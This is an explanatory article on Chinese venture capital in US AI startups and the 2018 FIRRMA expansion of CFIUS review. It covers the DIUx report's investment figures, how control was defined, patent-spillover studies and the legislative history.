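# Chinese Venture Capital in US AI Startups and the 2018 Expansion of CFIUS Review

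## Startup investment and CFIUS review before 2018

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. Until 2018 it could review only deals that might give a foreign investor control of the business, so it could not review a small shareholding with few rights attached. In January 2018 *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (Brown and Singh, 2018) argued that Chinese investors were gaining access to artificial intelligence and other new technologies by investing in American startups. Brown and Singh wrote it for Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), the Pentagon's office for working with commercial technology companies. That August Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). CFIUS can now also review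 certain noncontrolling investments in businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2025).

### How a startup raises money

A startup whose sales don't yet cover its expenses raises money by selling new shares in successive rounds. The seed round usually funds an unproven idea, and later rounds are called Series A, Series B and so on. Scott Kupor, then managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and chair of the industry's trade association, described the practice to the Senate Banking Committee in *Written Testimony of Scott Kupor* (2018). Several investors often buy into a round together. One of them, the lead, negotiates the main terms, often takes a board seat and often puts up about half the money.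 Other new investors and existing shareholders supply the rest.

The resulting stakes are small. If investors value a company at $40 million and put in another $10 million, the company is then worth $50 million and together they hold a fifth of it. A lead investor who supplied half the money has 10%, and a co-investor who supplied $2.5 million has 5%.

An investor's access to company information depends less on the size of its stake than on its contract. A director sees confidential papers in order to vote on matters such as the budget and the choice of chief executive. An investor who cannot get a director's seat may negotiate the right to send an observer, who can attend board meetings and normally read the same papers but cannot vote. A small shareholder with neither a director nor an observer typically receives little more than financial statements.

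Foreign money can enter a startup directly, when a foreign company, fund or individual buys shares in a funding round. Kupor noted that the investment arms of multinational corporations were increasingly joining American funds in the larger, later rounds. Foreign money can also enter through an American venture fund, with the foreign investor as a limited partner who puts money into the fund but does not manage it. The general partner runs the fund, chooses the startups and often sits on their boards.

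Limited partners usually learn little about the startups a fund invests in. According to Kupor, their agreement with the general partner entitles them to a share of the returns and regular financial reports, but gives them no say over investments. They get quarterly figures, sometimes a letter on market trends, and an annual meeting where a few founders may speak in general terms. A founder might say that the company is using machine learning to look for a drug against aging, but would not explain the method. A general partner who sits on a startup's board also owes that company a duty of confidentiality. Kupor was asking Congress to exempt funds with foreign partners from the new law, so he had reason to stress how little such partners learn. He acknowledged that the general partner may choose to tell them more. A large investor can also negotiate rights that the usual agreement doesn't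 include.

### CFIUS from 1975 to 2017

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS in May 1975 with an executive order, the White House's *Foreign Investment in the United States* (1975). Its six members were representatives of the State, Treasury, Defense and Commerce departments and two White House economic officials. Ford told them to monitor foreign investment and review any investments that might have major implications for the national interest, but he gave them no power to block any. According to a Treasury memorandum cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2016), the motive was to placate a Congress worried about oil-exporting countries buying American stocks and bonds. The committee met ten times in its first five years.

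Because the government had no power to block foreign takeovers, it had to find other ways to stop them. When a Japanese company tried to buy a maker of specialty steel in 1983, the Defense Department classified the firm's metals, which were used in military aircraft, and the buyer withdrew. In 1987 Fujitsu of Japan bid for Fairchild Semiconductor, a major supplier of chips to the military. Fujitsu dropped the bid under pressure, but the case did much to persuade Congress to pass the Exon-Florio provision of 1988, which let the President suspend or prohibit a foreign merger, acquisition or takeover. The President could act only if he found credible evidence that the foreign owner might threaten national security and judged that other laws were inadequate to deal with the threat. President Reagan assigned the review of deals to CFIUS.

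In 1992 Congress added a stricter rule for buyers controlled by foreign governments. In 2006 the committee decided that the rule did not require a full investigation of a Dubai government company's purchase of operations at six American ports, and the decision caused a political controversy. The company agreed to sell the operations to an American owner, and in 2007 Congress passed the Foreign Investment and National Security Act, which established the committee in statute. From 2008 the committee had nine full members: the heads of the Treasury, State, Defense, Commerce, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security departments, the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House science office. The Director of National Intelligence supplied a threat analysis of each deal but had no vote.

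Filing with CFIUS was voluntary. The parties to a deal sent the committee a notice, often after showing its staff a draft, and the committee then had 30 days to review the deal. If concerns remained, it could investigate for another 45 days. The United States Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* (2010) gave the President 15 days after that to announce a decision and barred the courts from reviewing his findings.

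Most foreign buyers did not file with CFIUS, which reviewed fewer than a tenth of foreign acquisitions in the three years from 2005, according to the Department of the Treasury's *Regulations Pertaining to Mergers, Acquisitions, and Takeovers by Foreign Persons* (2008). Buyers of sensitive companies still had a strong reason to file. CFIUS could open a review on its own initiative, and an unreported deal within its jurisdiction remained open to a forced sale indefinitely, whereas the government ordinarily could not reopen a deal that the committee had cleared. In 2012, for example, Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought wind farm projects in Oregon without telling CFIUS. Some of them were near or inside restricted Navy airspace. The committee asked for a filing three months later, and in September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that the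 government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

Instead of a block, CFIUS could negotiate or impose a mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions that reduce the risk. For example, when the French company Alcatel bought Lucent in 2006, it accepted limits on its access to sensitive work at Bell Labs, Lucent's research arm. The Congressional Research Service found that companies had abandoned nearly half of the deals CFIUS investigated after 1990, rather than face a refusal.

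### What counted as control

Everything in this procedure depended on one word. Congress left its definition to the committee, and the rules of 2008 made control the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not the investor ever used it. An investor could hold that power through a majority of the votes, a "dominant minority" of them, board seats, a contract, an informal understanding with other shareholders, or other means. The important matters included:

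- selling the company's main assets, or merging or dissolving it
- closing or moving its research facilities
- approving its budget and major spending
- entering or ending significant contracts
- hiring and dismissing senior managers, or staff with access to sensitive technology
- setting the company's policy on its nonpublic technical information

The Treasury deliberately set no threshold for the percentage of shares or the number of board seats. Instead, it gave worked examples in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations Pertaining to Mergers, Acquisitions, and Takeovers by Foreign Persons* (2012). Each example assumes that there are no other relevant facts.

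| Foreign investor's position | Control? |
|---|---|
| 7% of the votes and the right to terminate significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% and vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13%, one of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| Five unrelated investors with 10% each, who vote as a block by agreement | Yes, together |
| The same five with no agreement or understanding | No |
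| Limited partner with 49% of a fund that the general partner alone runs | No |
| The same partner with a veto over major investments and a say in who represents the fund on startups' boards | Yes, over the fund |

CFIUS could therefore review some minority investments before 2018. Brown and Singh wrote that it reviewed only deals with "a controlling interest", usually mergers and acquisitions, which is correct in the legal sense of control but misleading if readers take it to mean more than half the shares. CFIUS could already have had the authority to review a deal that gave a foreign lead investor 10% of a startup and a veto over its budget or its choice of executives. Ordinary protections for a minority shareholder, such as the right to buy more shares to avoid dilution or to block a sale of the whole company, did not by themselves amount to control.

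The 10% threshold is also misunderstood. The rules exempted a holding of 10% or less only if the investor held it "solely for the purpose of passive investment", and the right to appoint a director was enough to lose the exemption. But losing it did not by itself make the deal reviewable. In one of the Treasury's examples, a 5% stake with one of eleven board seats is not passive, but CFIUS would still have had to find control before it could act. Many investors had some influence and some access to information without having control, and the Treasury stated that such influence was not enough for CFIUS to review a deal.

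Many early investors in startups buy convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. To decide whether to count the rights those shares would bring, CFIUS considered how soon the notes would convert, whether the investor could trigger the conversion, and whether the size of the stake could be determined yet. The rules also excluded "start-up" investments, but the Treasury meant a foreign company building its own new business in the United States, not one buying into someone else's young company.

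The core definition of control still had the same wording after the reform, as of August 2026, in *§ 800.208 Control* of the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal rules.

### A case inside the limits and one outside

Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm headquartered in the United States, agreed to buy the Oregon chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor for $1.3 billion. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2017), Lattice had pledged to use the investment to expand its American workforce from 350 to 700. Lattice Semiconductor (2017) reported that CFIUS and the companies could not agree on mitigation measures. The committee therefore sent the case to President Trump with a recommendation to block the deal, which he did on September 13, 2017. Jalinous, Mildorf and Schomig (2017), in *CFIUS*, counted it as the fourth deal that a president had blocked under the statute.

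The purchase would have given Canyon Bridge control of Lattice, since it was buying the whole company. In the White House's *Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of Lattice Semiconductor Corporation* (2017), Trump found credible evidence that the purchasers might threaten national security "through exercising control" of Lattice. His list of purchasers included the Chinese investors behind the American fund. It named three Canyon Bridge companies in Delaware and the Cayman Islands, the firm's Delaware fund, the fund's limited partner in Hong Kong, and that partner's parent, China Venture Capital Fund Corporation. Chinese state-owned entities owned the parent, according to the White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary on President Donald J. Trump's Decision*. The statement cited the possible transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's role in the deal, the security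 of the semiconductor supply chain and the US government's own use of Lattice products.

Suppose a Chinese internet company supplies the $2.5 million in the round described earlier, and the startup makes AI software. The investor gets 5% of the shares, an observer's seat and the standard minority protections. It cannot outvote the other shareholders or veto a budget, its observer has no vote on the board, and it has no understanding with other shareholders. The investor would not control the startup, and if the parties had filed a notice, CFIUS would have had to tell them in writing that the law did not apply. The Treasury's examples include a 5% purchase with the same result.

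Yet the observer may hear the founders discuss what their models can do, which research has failed and whom they hope to hire. If the investor also held a veto over the dismissal of the chief executive, the deal would have been reviewable, even though the investor's access to technical information would be the same. The old rules counted the power to set the startup's policy on confidential technical information as control, but not permission to read that information.

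### Export controls

The government's other main tool was export control. A company needs a license to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad, or to share certain technology with foreign nationals inside the United States. The items are on official lists, chiefly the US Munitions List for military articles and the Commerce Control List, which includes civilian products with military uses. These controls apply regardless of who owns the company. A startup working on a listed missile component could not show the design to a Chinese shareholder without a license.

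But the lists describe particular items, often by their technical performance, and a young company with an unfinished program seldom had anything that matched an entry. Buying shares is also not an export. Brown and Singh, who wanted the government to have stronger tools, wrote that the controls "were not designed to govern early-stage technologies or investment activity". They also argued that the system relied on separating military from civilian uses, which is hard with a technology as general as AI, and that controls work well only if allies adopt them too, which takes a long time. In the invented case, the observer who heard how the startup trained its models would probably have learned nothing that required a license.

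## What the DIUx report found about Chinese investment in AI startups

The importance of these gaps in CFIUS review and export control depended on how many small stakes Chinese investors were buying in American startups and what they learned from them. Brown and Singh based their argument on the premises that Chinese investors took part in a large and growing share of American startup funding, including in AI, and that a stake gave an investor access to the startup's technology.

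### From draft to publication

Ash Carter, defense secretary under President Obama, commissioned the study and chose Michael Brown to lead it, according to Defense News' *DoD concerned with Chinese investments in US high-tech startups* (2017). Brown had run the cybersecurity company Symantec until August 2016. His co-author, Pavneet Singh, had worked on the White House staff, managing economic relations with China and India.

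In March 2017 The New York Times learned the contents of a draft circulating among senior Trump administration officials. The draft already made the report's main argument, and PYMNTS, a trade news site, quoted its warning that the United States might lose its technological superiority if China had access to the same new technologies at the same time. Reuters journalists saw the paper in June. Their story, published by Fortune as *U.S. May Restrict Chinese Investment in Silicon Valley AI* (2017), singled out AI and machine learning as fields of particular concern.

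The news site Defense One requested the paper that month under the Freedom of Information Act. The Pentagon refused, although the paper contained nothing classified. In March 2018, it posted the final version on the DIUx website without an announcement. This account comes from a Defense One article that the Coalition for Prosperous America reposted as *This Pentagon Paper Explains Why the Trump Administration Is Reining In Tech*. Senator John Cornyn had cited the paper in the spring of 2017 to argue for a new law. For about a year, officials and legislators were using figures that the public could not check.

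### How much of the money was Chinese

The figures came from CB Insights, a commercial database of startup funding. Brown and Singh counted venture rounds at every stage from January 2010 to October 2017, and treated mainland China and Hong Kong as one. They identified 537 Chinese investors, including wealthy individuals, corporations, banks and government bodies.

These investors took part in 1,201 financings worth about $31 billion, or 8% of the $372 billion that American technology startups raised in those years. The number of financings rose from 29 in 2010 to 271 in 2015, when they were worth $11.5 billion. The number then stopped growing, with 273 financings in 2016 and 218 in the first ten months of 2017, and the value fell to about $6 billion in each of those years.

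Rounds with at least one Chinese investor totaled $11.5 billion in 2015, or 16% of the $72 billion value of that year's technology deals. That total counts the full value of each round, however little the Chinese investor paid. In their summary, Brown and Singh wrote that China had participated in about 16% of all venture deals that year, but the 16% in their data is a share of deal value.

Kupor illustrated the problem to the Senate with a startup that raises $50 million, $10 million of it from a Chinese investor. Databases usually list who took part in a round but not how much each investor paid, so they may record a $50 million deal with Chinese participation. The press repeated such totals as if all the money were Chinese. Defense News, also citing CB Insights, reported that Chinese firms had invested $9.9 billion in startups in 2015. Brown and Singh estimated that Chinese investors themselves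 contributed $3–4 billion that year, or 4–6% of the $72 billion.

Kupor used figures from a rival database, PitchBook, which recorded 8,076 venture deals in the United States in 2017. Of these, 260, or 3.2%, had a Chinese investor. Most of the gap between his percentage and the 16% comes from counting deals instead of dollars. By value, PitchBook's figure for 2015 was slightly higher than the one from CB Insights.

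| Chinese share of US venture funding | Source | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full value of rounds with a Chinese investor | Brown and Singh | 16% | about 10% |
| Full value of rounds with a Chinese investor | Kupor | 18% | 11% |
| Number of rounds with a Chinese investor | Kupor | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Chinese investors' own money | Brown and Singh | 4–6% | no estimate |
| Chinese investors' own money, upper limit | Kupor | no estimate | 5.5% |

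For the upper limit, Kupor assumed that a Chinese investor had led each of the 260 rounds and provided half the money. He thought the true amount was much lower.

All these figures leave out some Chinese money. The databases do not always list every investor in a round, and they do not show Chinese limited partners in American funds. Kupor guessed that such partners supplied less than 5% of the money committed to American venture funds. He had no precise data, and as the industry's representative he had an interest in giving a low estimate.

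For AI, Brown and Singh counted 81 financings worth $1.3 billion, 69 of them since the start of 2014. AI made up about 7% of the financings with Chinese investors and 4% of their value. The $1.3 billion is again the full value of the rounds. If Chinese investors contributed the same share of it as they did of all rounds in 2015, they put roughly $340–450 million into American AI startups over nearly eight years. The count may be too low if the database listed companies such as Zoox, a self-driving car developer that raised $200 million in 2016, under another category.

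Brown and Singh also wrote that Chinese investors were "particularly active" in AI, robotics, virtual and augmented reality, and financial technology. These four fields accounted for 40% of the value of rounds with Chinese participation in 2016, twice the 2015 share. But almost a third of the four fields' total came from a single round of about $800 million for the augmented reality company Magic Leap. Without that round, their share would have been about 31%. Brown and Singh gave no total for American AI funding, so readers can't tell from their figures whether Chinese investors favored AI more than other investors did.

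Both databases show that Chinese investment rose up to 2015. The Chinese share of the money was probably around a twentieth, however, and AI was a small part of that. The small share weakens the case less than it may seem to, because if a 5% stake is enough to learn how a startup's technology works, the number of startups matters more than the number of dollars.

### Which investors counted as Chinese

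Another weakness in the data is that the count of startups depends on who is classed as a Chinese investor. Brown and Singh named seven firms as examples of Chinese venture investors. One was HAX, a Shenzhen program that gives young hardware companies between $25,000 and $100,000 each and helps them prepare a product for manufacture. They wrote that HAX had joined "nearly half of all deals involving Chinese investors" between 2014 and 2016, or 14 of 29.

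The 29 deals are apparently only those in robotics, since the report counts 29 robotics deals and its chart shows 731 deals in total for those three years. That would mean HAX accounted for almost half of the robotics deals. Its investments included a robotic mouse for cats and a robot that sorts office trash.

HAX belongs to the venture firm SOSV, which Brown and Singh placed in Shenzhen. SOSV considers itself American. The trade publication AVCJ reported in July 2019 that the firm is not headquartered in China, raises no money from Chinese limited partners and makes few investments in China. Several other firms on the list also disputed being labeled Chinese. If HAX is American and no other Chinese investor joined those 14 rounds, the robotics count for the three years falls from 29 to 15. The dollar totals would change much less, because HAX invests little in each company. A startup that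 develops its product in Shenzhen may well share knowledge with people there, but a law on foreign investors would not prevent that.

The role of the Chinese state is also hard to establish. Kupor believed that nearly all the direct investors were private: family offices, which manage the wealth of rich families, or internet companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Brown and Singh listed five government-backed funds in Silicon Valley, but two had made no startup investments, including the one that had raised the most so far, $500 million. They cited awards from the science ministry and a Beijing city committee as evidence that the government sponsored another firm, Sinovation, but awards are weak evidence of state direction. They argued more broadly that the Communist Party has enough influence over private companies to make their investments serve national goals. Ownership records can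 neither confirm nor refute that.

### Whether a stake gives access to technology

Brown and Singh reasoned that investors in young companies see technology before anyone has turned it into a product, so a Chinese investor would gain experience with it as early as its American rivals. Commercial AI may also have military uses. For example, software that recognizes faces in photographs on a social network can also track a suspect. China's published industrial plans call for acquiring foreign expertise, and Brown and Singh wrote that many of its government-funded venture firms want skilled recruits and experience with advanced technology as well as profit.

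The report's evidence is weakest on whether Chinese investors learned anything useful by owning shares. Brown and Singh did not say how many of them had board seats, board observers or rights to technical information. They described a few cases, but acknowledged that these were too few to establish a standard method.

The DIUx report describes the case of Quixey, a Silicon Valley startup that made software for searching inside mobile apps. The Chinese internet company Alibaba was a large investor in Quixey and one of its most important customers. According to the report, which relies on a Washington Post article, Alibaba refused to pay for custom work on Alibaba's operating system, and Quixey ran short of cash. Alibaba then negotiated favorable terms for new financing, which put it in a better position to bid for the company or its technology later. The case shows how an investor who is also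 a customer can put pressure on a startup. But Alibaba applied that pressure by withholding payment as a customer, and the report's account does not describe any technology that Alibaba obtained as a shareholder.

The sale of a stake in Neurala, an AI startup in Boston, is closer to the kind of deal at issue. Neurala had shown the secretary of the US Air Force a ground drone from a consumer electronics store that it had programmed to recognize and follow her. She was enthusiastic, Neurala's chief executive told Defense News, but "No one followed up." The company later sold a minority stake to Haiyin Capital, a Chinese fund backed by the state-run Everbright Group. The chief executive said Neurala had taken major precautions to keep its source code from the Chinese investors. If so, the military may instead have lost a potential supplier, because a startup with Chinese shareholders may become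 off-limits to the Pentagon, a problem Brown and Singh also described.

### Evidence from patents

Cases like these cannot show how often investors learn from startups. *Fencing off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2020) looked more broadly for knowledge spillovers, meaning technical knowledge that passes from one firm to another without a sale. It covered investments by 344 foreign corporations from 32 countries in 3,560 American startups between 1976 and 2015. About half of the startups held patents.

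They took each country's first investment in a given field of technology and compared its patenting there in the five years before and after. Patenting might have risen anyway, so they matched each field with another in which the same country had a similar record of patents and citations but never invested. Suppose a Japanese company buys into a battery startup. If Japan's patenting in batteries then rises by 30%, and its patenting in the matched field by 10%, the difference is about 18%, since 1.30 divided by 1.10 is 1.18. The calculation used this equation:

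ln(1 + *y*) = *β*₁ Post + *β*₂ (Post × Treated) + country-and-field effects + year effects + error

Here *y* is the number of patents a country applied for in a field in one year. Post is 1 from the year of the investment onward and 0 before, and Treated is 1 for the field that received the investment. *β*₂ measures the extra change in that field. It was 0.171, or about 19% more patents. For citations to earlier patents in the field, it was 0.313, or about 37% more. The two groups of fields followed similar trends before the investments and diverged afterward. The result was similar when Akcigit and colleagues used the same field in a country that had not invested as the comparison.

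Two further results fit the idea that companies invest to learn. Countries were more likely to invest in fields where they were behind the United States. After investing in a startup, a corporation was also almost twice as likely to cite the startup's patents in a given year, though that comparison had no control group.

For Chinese corporations alone, the estimate was 0.397, or about 49% more patents. This estimate uses only a twentieth of the observations, and its 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 86%, so the true effect could be the same as for all countries together. Chinese investors also entered late in the sample, which ends in 2015. The largest sources of capital in the sample were Japan, Germany and Switzerland.

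These findings do not establish that the investments caused the learning. A company entering a field may invest in a startup and hire its own engineers at the same time, and its patents would then rise even if it learned nothing from the startup. *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2024), a later summary, describes the results as correlations. Patents are also public, so a citation may show only that the investor was paying attention to the startup, not that it had seen anything confidential.

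The findings therefore give moderate support to the worry about corporations such as Baidu and Tencent, but much less to the same worry about Chinese venture funds and individuals, which the study left out. The study also has no separate result for AI. The effect was about 26% in fields whose patents cite more academic research, which AI may resemble, and about 11% in fields whose patents cite less. But AI researchers also publish much of their work, and investors gain less from a stake when they could learn the same things by reading. Akcigit and colleagues also did not compare investors who had a board seat or observer with those who had neither, which is the comparison most relevant to a law about such rights.

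They also built a model to weigh the benefits of foreign money against its risks. In the model, an American company competes with a foreign one in each industry. When a startup that could replace the American leader can't find money at home, the lagging foreign company may fund it in return for half the profits and faster learning. The government can make such investments more or less expensive. The model includes a security cost of *χ*Ω²*Y*, where *χ* is a constant, Ω measures how many foreign companies hold such investments and *Y* is national output. Doubling the number of these companies quadruples the cost.

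The best policy depends on the size of that cost, which Akcigit and colleagues could not observe. They first set it at 1.6% of GDP, their figure for US spending on developing and deploying nuclear weapons in the five decades after the Second World War. In their model, the government should cut barriers to foreign corporate investors by about half at that level, but raise them if the cost is 2.3% of GDP. The model also assumes that foreign companies fund only startups that Americans have turned down, which makes openness look better than it would if foreign money sometimes displaced American money.

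### Kateeva

The history of Kateeva, which makes equipment for producing flat screens, shows why a startup might turn to Chinese investors and what can happen afterward. Akcigit and colleagues based their account partly on a conversation with Alain Harrus, its chief executive from 2013 to 2020. Three researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the company in 2008 to develop federally funded work on organic light-emitting diodes, which are used in phone screens and some military displays. Kateeva moved to Silicon Valley and raised three rounds from American venture firms.

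By 2013 those investors were losing patience. Kateeva needed more time and money than they had expected, and venture capital was moving toward software. An order from Samsung kept the company in business. In 2016 Kateeva raised $88 million, mostly from Chinese investors. Two of the leading investors, the screen makers BOE and TCL, were also its customers. Another, Redview Capital, had grown out of a firm run by the son of a former Chinese premier.

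Kateeva planned to list its shares in New York but dropped the plan in 2018 when market conditions worsened. Late in 2019, it nearly ran out of cash and borrowed $15 million from a Chinese finance company. The loan gave Chinese investors control of the board. Layoffs followed, and most of the original executives left. Akcigit and colleagues expected the company to move much of its manufacturing to China.

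The Kateeva case is better evidence of a technology company coming under Chinese control than anything Brown and Singh described, but it is not an AI case. The decisive step was also a change of control, which CFIUS could review even under the old rules. American investors had the chance to keep funding the company too. Blocking the 2016 round might have kept Kateeva's technology out of Chinese hands, or it might have put the company out of business three years earlier.

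### What Brown and Singh recommended

Brown and Singh described startup investment as one of several ways technology reached China, along with espionage, computer intrusions, university research and the recruitment of engineers. They did not claim it was the main one, and called it a small part of Chinese investment in the United States. As defensive measures, they recommended reforming CFIUS, strengthening export controls, reconsidering immigration policy for foreign science students and spending more on counterintelligence. They also wanted the government to fund more basic research, noting that federal research spending had fallen from 2% of GDP in the 1960s to 0.7%.

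The DIUx report recommended that CFIUS review cover deals that can transfer technology without giving a foreign investor control, including minority investments, joint ventures and purchases of assets from bankrupt companies. It cited the FIRRMA bill, introduced in 2017, as a way to do this. CFIUS was already reviewing about 150 deals a year without its own budget, and the report warned that nobody had the staff to monitor the committee's mitigation agreements.

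Brown and Singh did not specify which technologies the government should protect. The Pentagon had no agreed list of emerging technologies, and AI was an especially difficult case. They expected export controls on such a broad technology to be highly controversial because its largest markets were civilian. They also warned that controls without allied support could speed up AI development abroad.

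## How Congress extended review to non-controlling stakes

FIRRMA was already before Congress when Brown and Singh finished their report. Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, introduced it as S. 2098 on November 8, 2017, with eight other senators from both parties. Representative Robert Pittenger, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 4311 (Wolf, Savio and Davis, 2017, *Proposed Bill Seeks to Expand Scope of U.S. Foreign Investment Reviews*). President Trump was in China meeting President Xi Jinping at the time. Cornyn said "China is eating our lunch" when he gave his reason for the bill at the press conference in Washington, the law firm Steptoe reported.

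The Senate Banking Committee (2018) held three hearings before publishing a revised draft in May 2018. The House Financial Services Committee approved a new House version, H.R. 5841, 53–0, and the full House debated it on June 26 (Congressional Record 2018). By then the Senate had put its own version into the annual defense authorization bill. Congress reconciled the two, and Trump signed the result on August 13 as part of Title XVII of Public Law 115-232, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deadlines, Programs, and Regulations Mandated by FIRRMA* (2019).

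Few companies opposed the bill in public. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist who worked in the CFIUS bureaucracy while the government was implementing the law, studied the lobbying in *Securitized political economy, investment regulation and business influence in a geoeconomic era* (2025). She found that only four of the 27 witnesses at seven congressional hearings came from technology or finance. She counted 242 organizations that lobbied on the subject from 2017 to 2020, compared with 1,265 that lobbied on tariffs in the same period. Cornyn had told the Senate that opponents wanted to "bolster their bottom line" at the expense of national security, and companies worried about looking unpatriotic. They left most of the lobbying to trade associations, which focused on a few technical provisions and eventually endorsed the bill.

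### How much the DIUx report mattered

In the House debate, members named AI as one of several technologies at risk. Maxine Waters of California, the senior Democrat on the Financial Services Committee, said the main concern was Chinese investment in early-stage American technologies with possible military uses, "including artificial intelligence and robotics". Ed Royce, chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, listed technologies that new export controls might cover, including AI, robotics, virtual and augmented reality, and financial technology. These were the four fields in which Brown and Singh had found Chinese investors particularly active, though neither Waters nor Royce mentioned their report.

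There is some direct evidence that the report influenced the law. Cornyn used the draft in 2017 to argue for new legislation, and Brown testified before a House subcommittee. The strongest claim comes from a less independent source, the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a federal program that places technology specialists in government. Brown wrote the report as a fellow in that program. The program's account, *Exploring China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, calls his research and testimony "influential" in the passage of FIRRMA and repeats the report's mistaken figure for the Chinese share of venture deals.

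Pittenger gave the House a different account of the bill's origins. He said he had worked on CFIUS for nearly three years and had campaigned against Chinese bids for the Chicago Stock Exchange, the money transfer company MoneyGram and Lattice Semiconductor. That campaign drew Cornyn's attention, and they spent a year drafting the bill. All three were takeover bids, so they don't explain why the bill also covered small stakes in startups.

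The findings at the start of the Act cite the Commerce Department and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), but not DIUx. The GAO found that the number of deals CFIUS reviewed grew by 55% from 2011 to 2016, while the staff assigned to them grew by 11%. Both the bill and the DIUx report's recommendations covered minority stakes, joint ventures and purchases out of bankruptcy. But the senators were drafting the bill while the report was circulating in draft, so we can't tell from the overlap who influenced whom. Brown and Singh probably supplied much of the argument about startups, but it is impossible to tell whether Congress would have left out small stakes without their work.

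### Which small stakes count

The first bill, S. 2098, would have given CFIUS authority over any foreign investment in a critical technology or critical infrastructure company unless the investment was "passive". Its text, in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2017), made that exemption hard to obtain. An investor would have lost it by seeing any company information that other investors did not, even a sales forecast, or by having a "parallel strategic partnership" with the startup. A small stake would not have preserved the exemption, because the bill required CFIUS to disregard how small it was.

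The final text, in the U.S. Congress' *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018), works the other way around. A noncontrolling investment in a covered business is reviewable only if it gives the foreign investor at least one of the following:

- access to material nonpublic technical information
- a seat or an observer on the board, or the right to nominate someone to it
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data

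For critical technologies, "material" information is nonpublic information needed to design, develop, test or produce them. It does not include financial information about the company's performance.

The House version did not explicitly mention board seats. During the debate, Denny Heck, a Democrat from Washington, asked Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican who had helped write the bill, to confirm that "involvement" in decisions included a board seat, an observer or a right to nominate a director. Barr answered that it could. The final Act removed the doubt by listing all three, as the Senate version had.

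| | First bill, November 2017 | Final Act, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Critical technology and critical infrastructure | The same, plus sensitive personal data |
| Starting point | Reviewable unless passive | Reviewable only with a listed right |
| Technical information | Any that is nonpublic | Only if material |
| Other information | Any that some investors lack | Not a test |
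| Role in decisions | On any matter | Only on technology, infrastructure or data |
| Business ties to the startup | Enough to make a stake reviewable | Not a test |

Under both the first bill and the final Act, CFIUS could review a hypothetical Chinese internet company's 5% stake in an AI startup if the stake came with a board observer seat and the startup was a covered business. Under the first bill, a stake could also have come under review solely because the investor was a major customer of the startup, as Alibaba was of Quixey. Under the final Act, such a stake is reviewable only if the investor has one of the listed rights.

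The Act also covers later changes to an investor's rights. If an investor buys a small stake with no special rights and the startup gives it a board seat two years later, CFIUS can review the change.

Congress also narrowed the term "critical technologies". S. 2098 would have let CFIUS identify them by regulation and included emerging technologies that could be essential to the country's technological advantage. The venture industry objected that nobody could know in advance what that meant. According to the National Venture Capital Association's *Foreign Investment Bill and its Impact on the VC and Startup Ecosystem*, written just before the final vote, the final Act uses categories that come mostly from export control lists. An agency that wants to add a technology must first get it onto those lists. An AI startup therefore does not fall under the law just because it works on AI, even though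 AI was among the legislators' main examples.

### American funds with foreign partners

Many American venture funds raise part of their money abroad, and the first bill did not specify how it applied to them. Kupor told the Senate that a fund might have to file with CFIUS merely because some of its limited partners were foreign. Filing when the fund raised its money would make little sense, since a fund lasts about ten years and most of the startups it will back don't exist yet. If it filed before each investment instead, a startup might wait four months or more for its money.

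Kupor asked Congress to state that foreign limited partners neither bring a fund's investments under review nor make the fund itself foreign. Congress gave him part of this. Under the Act, a foreign limited partner may sit on a fund's advisory committee without making the fund's investments reviewable if:

- a general partner who is not foreign has exclusive management of the fund
- neither the committee nor the foreign partner can control the fund's investments or the general partner's decisions about the startups
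- the foreign partner cannot, on its own, choose, dismiss or set the pay of the general partner
- its place on the committee gives it no access to material nonpublic technical information

This protects the usual arrangement that Kupor described, but not a Chinese partner that uses its size to negotiate technical briefings. The clause also does not specify when a fund itself counts as foreign. Congress left CFIUS to further define "foreign person."

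Kupor made a broader argument against strict rules on his firm's website, a16z (2018), that April. He wrote that startups already guard their technology because they can't profit from an invention that a competitor has copied. This is a good reason to expect founders to keep their source code from an investor. But a founder's incentive is to protect the company's value, which a loss to national security may not reduce. A startup running out of money may also accept terms it would otherwise refuse.

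### Technology transferred to ventures abroad

Large companies fought hardest against a provision of S. 2098 that had little to do with startups. It would have required CFIUS to review cases in which an American critical technology company contributed intellectual property and related support to a foreign partner, for instance through a joint venture in China. Ordinary sales to customers were exempt. The sponsors wanted to close another loophole in the old law, since a Chinese company that could not buy an American firm might get the same knowledge by forming a joint venture with it.

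Bauerle Danzman recounts that Christopher Padilla, an executive at IBM, which had extensive business abroad, told Congress in January 2018 that the bill could be the "most economically harmful imposition of unilateral trade restrictions" in decades. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represented most large American technology companies, lobbied to remove the provision. Business groups argued that export controls were the right tool because they apply to particular technologies wherever a company sends them. The groups also had better connections at the Commerce Department, which issues most export licenses for civilian technology, than at CFIUS.

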